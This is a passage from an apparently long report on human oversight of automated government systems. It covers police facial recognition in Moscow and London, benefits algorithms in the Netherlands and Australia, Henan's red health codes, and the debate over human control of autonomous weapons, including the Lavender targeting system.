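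The European Court held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. He had endangered nobody, and the Court found the use of his biometric data particularly intrusive. It warned that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, which made it hard for Glukhin to prove what they had done. Without such a record, a supervisor or judge would also struggle to check an alert afterwards.

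People whom the police stop in the Moscow metro today no longer have this remedy. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022, six months after the Council of Europe expelled it. The European Court of Human Rights could still decide Glukhin's case because a state that leaves remains responsible for what it did while it was bound by the Convention. But his victory had little practical effect, because under a Russian law of June 2022 the authorities will not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March of that year.

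That leaves the Russian courts, which had upheld Glukhin's fine. In 2019 a Moscow court also dismissed a lawsuit by the activist Alyona Popova to stop the authorities using facial recognition on the city's cameras. The 2006 right against solely automated decisions is unlikely to help, since the police can say an officer decided to make the arrest.

### Britain: from watchlist to stop

British police also compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The main user is London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). Its September 2024 policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be nearby. It also sets out who may go on the watchlist. Senior officers authorise each deployment after considering whether it is proportionate, including whether it might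 deter people from protesting.

The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.64. If there is no match, it deletes the person's biometric data immediately. If there is a match, a trained officer reviews it and officers on the street decide whether to stop the person, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. More than one person may therefore look at a match, but the EU's two-person check also requires separate confirmations.

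Even when a match is correct, the officer still has to decide what to do, because not everyone on the watchlist is wanted for arrest. Some are sex offenders whom the police want to check for breaches of their conditions. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

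The Metropolitan Police publishes the results of its live facial recognition. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The system falsely flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

The Met gives its error rate as 0.0003 per cent of all the faces it scanned, but an officer with an alert on her screen needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. South West Londoner, a local news site, puts that share at 0.56 per cent in 2025, or about one in 180, down from 87.5 per cent in 2020. This improvement may also make human review harder. Officers had good reason to doubt every alert in 2020, but an officer who has seen 179 correct ones in a row may not look closely at the next, which is how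 automation bias develops.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to prove that the software is biased, and the National Physical Laboratory's tests found it balanced at the thresholds the Met uses. But if the software were equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight out of ten would be surprising unless close to half of the people scanned were black. A watchlist with many black faces could also produce this pattern, even if the software were fair.

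The number of arrests depends heavily on where the cameras are. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met plans to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Rail police in London spent £320,000 on scanning over 500,000 faces, which produced one false match and no direct arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The Home Office credits the Croydon pilot with arrests of people suspected of rape and kidnap. It also cites a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the area from the previous year, but that comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

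### The Thompson stop

On 23 February 2024 the cameras flagged Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, near London Bridge. The software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents.

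Thompson's documents were independent evidence that should help an officer override a false match. The officers may have trusted the software more than the documents, or they may have suspected that the documents were false. Human involvement did not correct the mistake quickly, but the officers eventually let him go without arresting him.

### From Bridges to the promised law

Thompson could challenge the Met in court, and an earlier case gave him some reason for hope. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that use unlawful because the force's rules did not say clearly enough who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The force had pointed out that an officer reviewed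 every match, but the judges said that humans make mistakes too.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who heads the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy still left officers too much freedom, but they lost in April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy's limits on watchlists and locations, and its chain of authorisation, remedied the defects identified in *Bridges*. The policy lets the police use "operational experience" to identify crime hotspots, but the judges read this as the force's collective experience rather than an individual officer's hunch.

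The judgment does not settle whether the technology is justified, because the claimants accepted that police may use it in principle and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached equality law. Page (2026) criticises this narrow framing in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* for leaving significant questions unanswered. The case was also about where, why and against whom the police may use the cameras, so it did not establish how long officers may keep questioning someone who shows them valid documents. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

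Parliament has never passed a law specifically on live facial recognition. The government consulted on one between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November. Under these plans, police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area, and would need independent tests for bias. A new watchdog would monitor them. If a force seriously broke the rules, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop it from using the technology.

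These plans would give Britain a specialised outside body that could stop the system, which neither Moscow nor Xinjiang has. But the watchdog does not exist yet, and by mid-November the government had not introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks whether the new body will have enough resources and what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice. He has also seen police forces use the technology in different ways. Meanwhile, the government is paying to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition in England and Wales.

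### What an officer risks

In Xinjiang, an official who cleared a flagged person risked a lower score and possibly her own freedom. An innocent person she sent to a camp had nobody to complain to, and her superiors were demanding stricter checks. The form let her enter a harmless explanation, such as "renovation", but these pressures discouraged her from doing so.

Officers in the Moscow metro have less to decide. Once they confirm that a passenger is the woman in the operator's message, letting her go would mean ignoring a request from their own force. Arresting her is unlikely to get them into trouble, because the Russian courts accepted Glukhin's arrest and the European Court can no longer review new cases from Russia. But they might have to explain themselves if they stopped someone who only looked like her.

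British officers also have some reason to stop people when in doubt. An officer who lets a wanted man walk past will face difficult questions if he then attacks someone, and the Met presents arrests as proof that the technology works. Stopping the wrong person may take up only a few minutes of the officer's time. Thompson's lawsuit was about the force's policy, so it did not put the officers who had threatened him on trial.

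But an officer in London can let someone go without appearing disloyal, and may have to justify a bad stop to people her superiors do not control. Thompson told reporters what had happened to him and took the Met to the High Court. He lost, but the force had to explain its rules in public and still has to answer questions about its false alerts.

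## When oversight failed: benefits in the Netherlands and Australia, health codes in China

Mistakes in benefits systems can last for years, whereas a police officer who stops the wrong person often learns of it within minutes. Benefits mistakes reach people as official letters and debts, and few recipients know that thousands of others have had the same letter. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed families flagged by software that gave the officials no reasons. In Australia, the government took officials out of most of the checking and left people to disprove their own debts. In the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, officials caused the error themselves by overriding health-code software that had been right.

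### A score without reasons in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and works out afterwards how much each family was entitled to. The benefit covers up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for parents on low incomes, so they also owe the most if the authority reclaims it. In 2013 the authority began to use a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked:

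1. The model compared each application with past ones that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It added up points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.
2. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores.
3. Applications with the highest scores went to an official, and the authority suspended the family's payments.
4. The official investigated the application and could label the family as fraudulent, but had no information about why the score was high.

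An official who opened such a file knew that something might be wrong with it, but not what. If the score was high partly because the mother was not Dutch, the official could not see this and discount it. She could only look for faults, and a single missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything the family had received and stop all future payments. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, was a poor fit for the fraud label because a person had decided on it.

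The authority also had a reason to find fault, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting them. Families with the fraud label who owed more than €3,000 automatically got a second label, for deliberate intent or gross negligence, and could no longer repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

Amnesty International does not blame the model for all of this. Officials also discriminated without using it. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A reviewer who knew the reasons for a score could have protected some families, but the rules would still have let her demand tens of thousands of euros over a missing signature.

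### How the Dutch scandal came out

Four outside bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. But the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the authority's all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

Lawyers, members of parliament and journalists kept asking questions, and from 2018 the affair became a national scandal. In 2020 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the tax authority had also kept secret blacklists of possible fraudsters for two decades, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

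The resignation had limited consequences for the politicians. Mark Rutte returned as prime minister a year later, in a coalition of the same four parties. Public prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, according to a Politico article in the files of the Maryland General Assembly, but the money stayed within the state.

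Victims have received a lot of money, but slowly. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. A quick first check had missed almost 15,000 of these victims. The finance ministry says the full assessment allowed more time and gave parents more room to tell their own story, which the original reviews had also lacked.

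The government told parliament that the total cost had reached about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). About 19,000 parents had asked for further damages by March 2026, and about 3,300 had completed that process. Judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The courts could not give the agency the staff or procedures it needed to work faster. The government hopes to finish paying parents by the end of 2027.

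### Robodebt and the missing reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in July 2015. Officials had previously investigated mismatches between benefit claims and tax records themselves, for instance by asking employers for payroll records. Robodebt automated most of this work. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

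Suppose a student in Brisbane earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while she is on benefits. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 a fortnight. It therefore infers that she hid A$500 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

The department then asked people like her to prove that they had not under-reported their income. Anyone who did not, perhaps because the payslips were five years old, received a demand for repayment. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business.

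A caseworker could have spotted the problem in the student's case by asking when she had worked. But bringing back a person to approve each letter would not have been enough, because the arithmetic was correct and the assumption behind it was flawed. Someone had to question the design, as government lawyers did in 2014 when they advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to the cabinet's budget committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

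### An ombudsman misled

By the end of 2016, Robodebt faced heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and the scheme resumed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found nine years later that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the social services department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Ombudsman was an outside forum with the power to ask the right question, but it based its conclusion on false information. This made matters worse, because the government could then cite an independent finding in the scheme's favour.

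Tribunals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-tier decisions rejected income averaging. The tribunal did not normally publish them and the department did not appeal against them, so each decision helped only the person who had won it.

Legal aid lawyers then took the issue to the Federal Court. In September 2019, while their case was pending, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, and the court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt of this kind had no legal basis. The Conversation credits the remedy to activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid.

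In August 2022, a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. It heard 115 witnesses, according to Information Age. They included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The government has cancelled the debts and repaid what it collected. It also settled a class action for A$112 million in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

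Few individuals have faced serious penalties. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a manager, had misled officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015. The Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised the scheme's development and later became prime minister.

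The Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not use key admissions witnesses had made to it. A separate public service inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the service's code of conduct. It could not penalise those who had left.

### Red codes in Henan

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in China needed a green code on a phone app to travel or enter most public places. Red codes were meant for infected people and their close contacts. In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan stopped paying out deposits, and customers began to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June many of them found that their codes had turned red.

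Some depositors' codes were green when they arrived and turned red after the authorities identified them as people with grievances, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. A woman in Qingdao, several hundred kilometres away, got a red code for Zhengzhou while still planning her trip. Zhengzhou's investigators later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, 446 of them in the city (Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*).

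More human control over the software would not have protected these depositors. The app's ordinary rules would have left their codes green, but officials used their power to override those rules. The two who made the decision worked on "social control" in the city's epidemic headquarters, where preventing a protest outside the banking regulator would have been part of their job.

The depositors exposed the abuse themselves by comparing codes and complaining online and to journalists. National media took up the story, and one family's five red codes turned green again on 14 June, the day of the most intense coverage. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the city's discipline authorities announced an investigation on Friday, 17 June. They published the punishments the following Wednesday.

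The most senior person they punished was Feng Xianbin, executive deputy secretary of the city party committee's politics and law commission. He lost his party post and his position. They demoted Zhang Linlin, who headed the city's Communist Youth League and was Feng's deputy in the epidemic headquarters. The authorities also disciplined three people who had carried out the order, one of whom Caixin Global (2022) describes as an executive of a big data company.

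### How party discipline works

The Communist Party has discipline commissions at every level from Beijing down to the counties. A city's commission answers to both the city's party committee and the provincial commission above it. Since 2018 these commissions have worked as one organisation with state supervision commissions, which have authority over everyone who holds a public post, including people outside the party.

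An investigation may begin with a complaint, a press report or an order from above. Investigators make initial inquiries and need approval to open a formal case. They can then question witnesses and, in serious cases, hold a suspect without access to a lawyer. After an internal review, the commission or the party committee decides on the penalty. Party penalties range from a warning to expulsion. The state supervisors can demote or dismiss people, and they pass cases to prosecutors if they suspect a crime.

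This is a complete accountability forum by Bovens's definition, and it is powerful. But it judges whether an official broke party or state rules, and repairing the harm is at most a secondary purpose. Feng could ask for a review of his penalty, while a depositor could report him but had no right to see the evidence, attend a hearing or appeal against a light punishment.

The depositors' other options were poor. They could in principle have brought an administrative lawsuit against a city agency, but not against the party bodies involved. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, told Sixth Tone that the announcement concerned an "intra-party punishment" and that legal liability required further investigation. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data, or offer compensation for the red codes. In mid-July, after a large protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial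 authorities began to repay deposits, starting with customers who had up to 50,000 yuan in the banks, but this did not address the misuse of the app.

The investigators also found that Feng and Zhang had acted without authorisation. This may be true, but the city's discipline commission answers partly to the city's party leaders, so it was badly placed to discover whether any of them had approved the plan. Nobody outside the party could check its finding.

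Three weeks after the punishments, some depositors' codes turned red again. Nine people in different provinces described this in Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), and several said their codes turned green as soon as they called Zhengzhou's hotline. About 400 depositors had been planning to gather in the city that day. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade. Sixth Tone interviewed only depositors, so a fault that also affected other people is possible, but the timing is hard to explain as chance. A commentary in the party's *People's Daily* demanded severe punishment for those responsible.

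### Amsterdam tests a model and drops it

Amsterdam started work on its Smart Check model in 2019 and developed it with the childcare scandal in mind. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, a job caseworkers did by hand. It scored 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of algorithm that shows how each factor contributes to the score, so that reviewers, unlike the Dutch tax officials, could see why an application was flagged.

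The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists three human steps after an application is flagged. One employee checked whether the application needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff also had training on automation bias.

Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. When they tried it on recent applications, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Whether such a model counts as biased depends on the measure, as the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show:

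| Measure, first version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be investigated needlessly, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. If the two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigation, adjustments generally cannot equalise all such measures at once. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It gave some past cases more weight than others in the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

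In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports.

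Human review worked here because the city counted how often reviewers found a flag was wrong and had decided beforehand which results would be unacceptable. It also let outsiders examine the system. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents under freedom of information rules, the city provided them at once. It could not share applicants' data, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals.

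The city listened less to the people the model would score. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates called for an end to the experiment, arguing that a model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. After dropping the model, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

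### Speed, rank and repair

| | People affected | Time until it stopped | Most senior people to face consequences | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 43,753 recognised victims | About six years | The cabinet, which resigned | At least €30,000 each |
| Robodebt | More than 400,000 | More than four years | Two former department heads, who had breached the code of conduct | Cancelled debts, refunds, settlements |
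| Henan red codes | 1,317 | Days, then more red codes in July | A deputy head of a city party commission | Green codes, no announced compensation |
| Smart Check | Nearly 1,600 applications | A few months | Nobody | A return to manual checks |

Defenders of democratic oversight say it corrects errors because outsiders can force the government to disclose them. Outsiders did eventually force disclosure. Without a royal commission that could demand documents, the public might never have learned about the 2014 legal advice. The depositors in Henan had no comparable way to find out who had passed on their bank details.

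But the outsiders had failed for years before they succeeded. The Ombudsman approved Robodebt, and the Council of State upheld the Dutch reclaims. Even an outside body with formal powers depends on honest answers, and on people who keep asking questions after it has found nothing wrong. Elections helped Australians learn the truth, because a new government set up the inquiry, but the old government had already ended the scheme under pressure from the courts.

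Zhengzhou punished those responsible within about two weeks of the first reports, whereas Robodebt continued for almost three years after public criticism began. This contrast could support the rival claim that hierarchies correct errors faster, but the errors were very different. An official can turn a code green in seconds, and no senior leader had publicly defended the red codes. Robodebt was a national budget measure, and ending it meant giving up expected savings and admitting that the government had taken people's money unlawfully.

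The surveillance campaign in Xinjiang is a closer Chinese counterpart to Robodebt because it was official policy. The party committee there responded to doubtful alerts by demanding stricter checks, so the hierarchy passed the error on faster. A democratic government can also act quickly, as Amsterdam did, when the system is small and nobody important has staked their reputation on it.

The quick correction in Henan depended on publicity too. *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, in the state-run Global Times, describes an investigation that followed complaints and press reports. The city had records of every code it changed, but nothing in the official account suggests that its supervisors noticed anything before the depositors complained. Censors let this story about local officials spread, though they could have suppressed it, and they are much less likely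 to allow one about a policy of the central leadership.

### Failures that nobody has exposed

All four cases are known because somebody exposed them, so they cannot show how often either kind of government corrects its errors. The missing cases probably make authoritarian states look better than they are, because reporters and courts there have fewer ways to uncover a failure. The six-system study that Bernard describes found the same gaps in information about oversight for the Xinjiang platform, Moscow's Sfera and Lavender, the Israeli army's system for identifying militants. Smart Check, also in the study, is far better documented although it did much less harm. The Israeli example suggests that security agencies can withhold information about oversight even in a country with competitive elections.

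Benefits offices in democracies probably have undiscovered failures too. Many people pay a small debt they don't owe rather than contest it, so complaints alone will not reveal these failures. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it needed a baseline for the model and gave them the same test.

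## Human control of weapons and nuclear decisions

An army cannot reverse a mistaken strike. The major military powers accept that people should keep some control over weapons that use AI, but they disagree about what counts as control and whether a treaty should require it. They do not divide neatly into democracies and autocracies. The United States and Russia both resisted a treaty at the United Nations in November 2026, while most elected governments in Europe and Latin America wanted one or were open to it.

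### How states word the requirement

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems". It requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or mines.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official 2018 paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the reference to human judgement but criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous.

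America's allies use different terms. According to The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, Britain's rules on military AI require "appropriate human oversight", while its wider doctrine uses the term "meaningful human control". NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

China supports banning only a very small class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point in their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of circumstances, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. It considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. Any army seems to have little reason to want a weapon with all five features, so such a ban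 would restrict China little.

Russia sees no need for new restrictions. Its delegate told a UN meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for complying with the laws of war, but that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control themselves, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

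Many other states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control". The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. For other autonomous weapons, it wants to limit what armies may target, where they may use the weapons and for how long.

### One drone under five wordings

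Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar vehicle it finds. The drone picks the vehicles itself. The officer is in the loop for the launch because the drone can't take off without her order. A soldier is on the loop for each strike because they can call it off, but only while the radio link works, and the enemy may jam it.

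| Wording | How it would classify the drone | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous weapon | Allowed after a senior review |
| China's 2022 paper | Probably not "unacceptable" | No ban, but jamming makes it doubtful that people can suspend it "at any time" |
| Russia's position | A weapon under existing law | Russia decides whether the officer's settings are enough control |
| ICRC's position | Autonomous weapon that needs strict limits | Might be lawful in an empty desert, but not in a town |
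| UN expert text of 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapon | Needs "control and human judgment", but the text is not binding |

A small change in the order can alter how the drone is treated. If the officer has identified a particular column of vehicles and the drone may attack only that column, the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous and would not require the senior review. If she tells it to attack armed men instead of radars, the ICRC would ban it, but the American and Russian positions would not change.

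The UN text, from a group of government experts, covers a system "capable of" identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without intervention by its operator. The group's Dutch chair said that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its purpose. Attackers who pick out a target group themselves, such as a particular formation, are doing something different from attackers who order a system to destroy any radar vehicle, which lets the system choose targets within a class.

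The emphasis on capability makes the definition wide. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that modern weapons draw on networks of sensors and software whose roles can change from one attack to the next. A sensor that is not itself a weapon might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could help find a target. It might then need the legal review that many states must give new weapons.

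### What the Pentagon's review involves

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's senior officials for policy and research and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A similar group, also entirely from the Pentagon, must approve it again before the armed forces use it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, because a person could not approve each interception in time. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

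The current version dates from January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called it "a clarification, not a major change" from the 2012 original. Breaking Defense likewise found that the update added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on development. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, says a weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

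The requirement of human judgement was still in place in the summer of 2026. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write it into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The draft would also require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Putting the requirement into law would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The Pentagon must already notify Congress of changes, but this does not give Congress the power to block them.

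The pressure to use such weapons is growing. In *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, Weaver (2026) reports that President Trump told the military in June to adopt AI faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo set deadlines for it two months later, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A few senior officials can review a handful of new weapons a year, but if the number rises sharply, they may face the same workload problem as the caseworker with two hundred flags to clear. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for the Pentagon to update its definitions.

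### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. Support for regulation is broad outside that forum. In committee, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). The United States voted against it, although it had supported a similar resolution the year before.

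The experts agreed on their text on 4 September 2026, after three years. It requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the laws of war, a requirement even Russia accepted. But the experts gave up a lot to reach consensus. In its December 2025 draft, the expert group, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), had told states to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. According to the United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair later removed a paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and others feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria's delegate regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing.

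Delegates also understood the agreed words differently. Turkey put on record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant, direct control over a weapon. Panama complained that there was no guidance on how to apply human control in practice. Two governments could therefore cite the same text and disagree about whether the officer's square on the map is enough control over the radar-hunting drone.

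More than 70 states nevertheless considered the experts' work a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed to start negotiating a treaty in November, but failed. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to draft an "instrument" and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law is sufficient.

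Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the result could be seen as a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, because the states most likely to use these weapons can still block a binding text in 2028.

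### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call* published an investigation of Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers described Lavender as software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

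According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. It then allowed staff to use the list widely for suspected junior militants. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike and dealt with dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers also said that superiors pressed them for more targets, and that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

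The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is permitted under international law and the army's directives.

The evidence is limited because the officers were anonymous and outsiders have not seen the system's logs, which could show how long reviewers spent on each name. But six people gave similar accounts, and in a lecture in early 2023 an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit had described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. The army's statement sets out what analysts are supposed to do, so it does not rule out twenty-second reviews by analysts who lacked the time to follow the rules.

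If the officers' account is right, Lavender had a human in the loop in the strictest sense, because a person approved every strike. By Baum and Laux's definition, though, the officer who authorised a strike was hardly an overseer. He saw a name and a score but had little independent evidence. He could be criticised for being slow, but apparently faced little risk of criticism for being wrong. He had no more than twenty seconds to decide, despite Israel's competitive elections, free press and strong supreme court.

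A Dutch parent harmed by a bad benefits system could vote, write to a member of parliament and hire a lawyer. The people on Lavender's list lived under Israeli bombing but had no vote in Israel, so the outside bodies that judge the Israeli army do not answer to them. The same is true of foreigners whom American drones target.

### Who reviews the commander

Armed forces review decisions to use force mainly through the chain of command. A commander answers to a superior, who can examine a strike and discipline those involved. Military lawyers advise on targets and new weapons. They can warn a commander that a strike would be unlawful, but the commander usually decides. The lawyers also belong to the same hierarchy and can be dismissed, as US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did with the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025.

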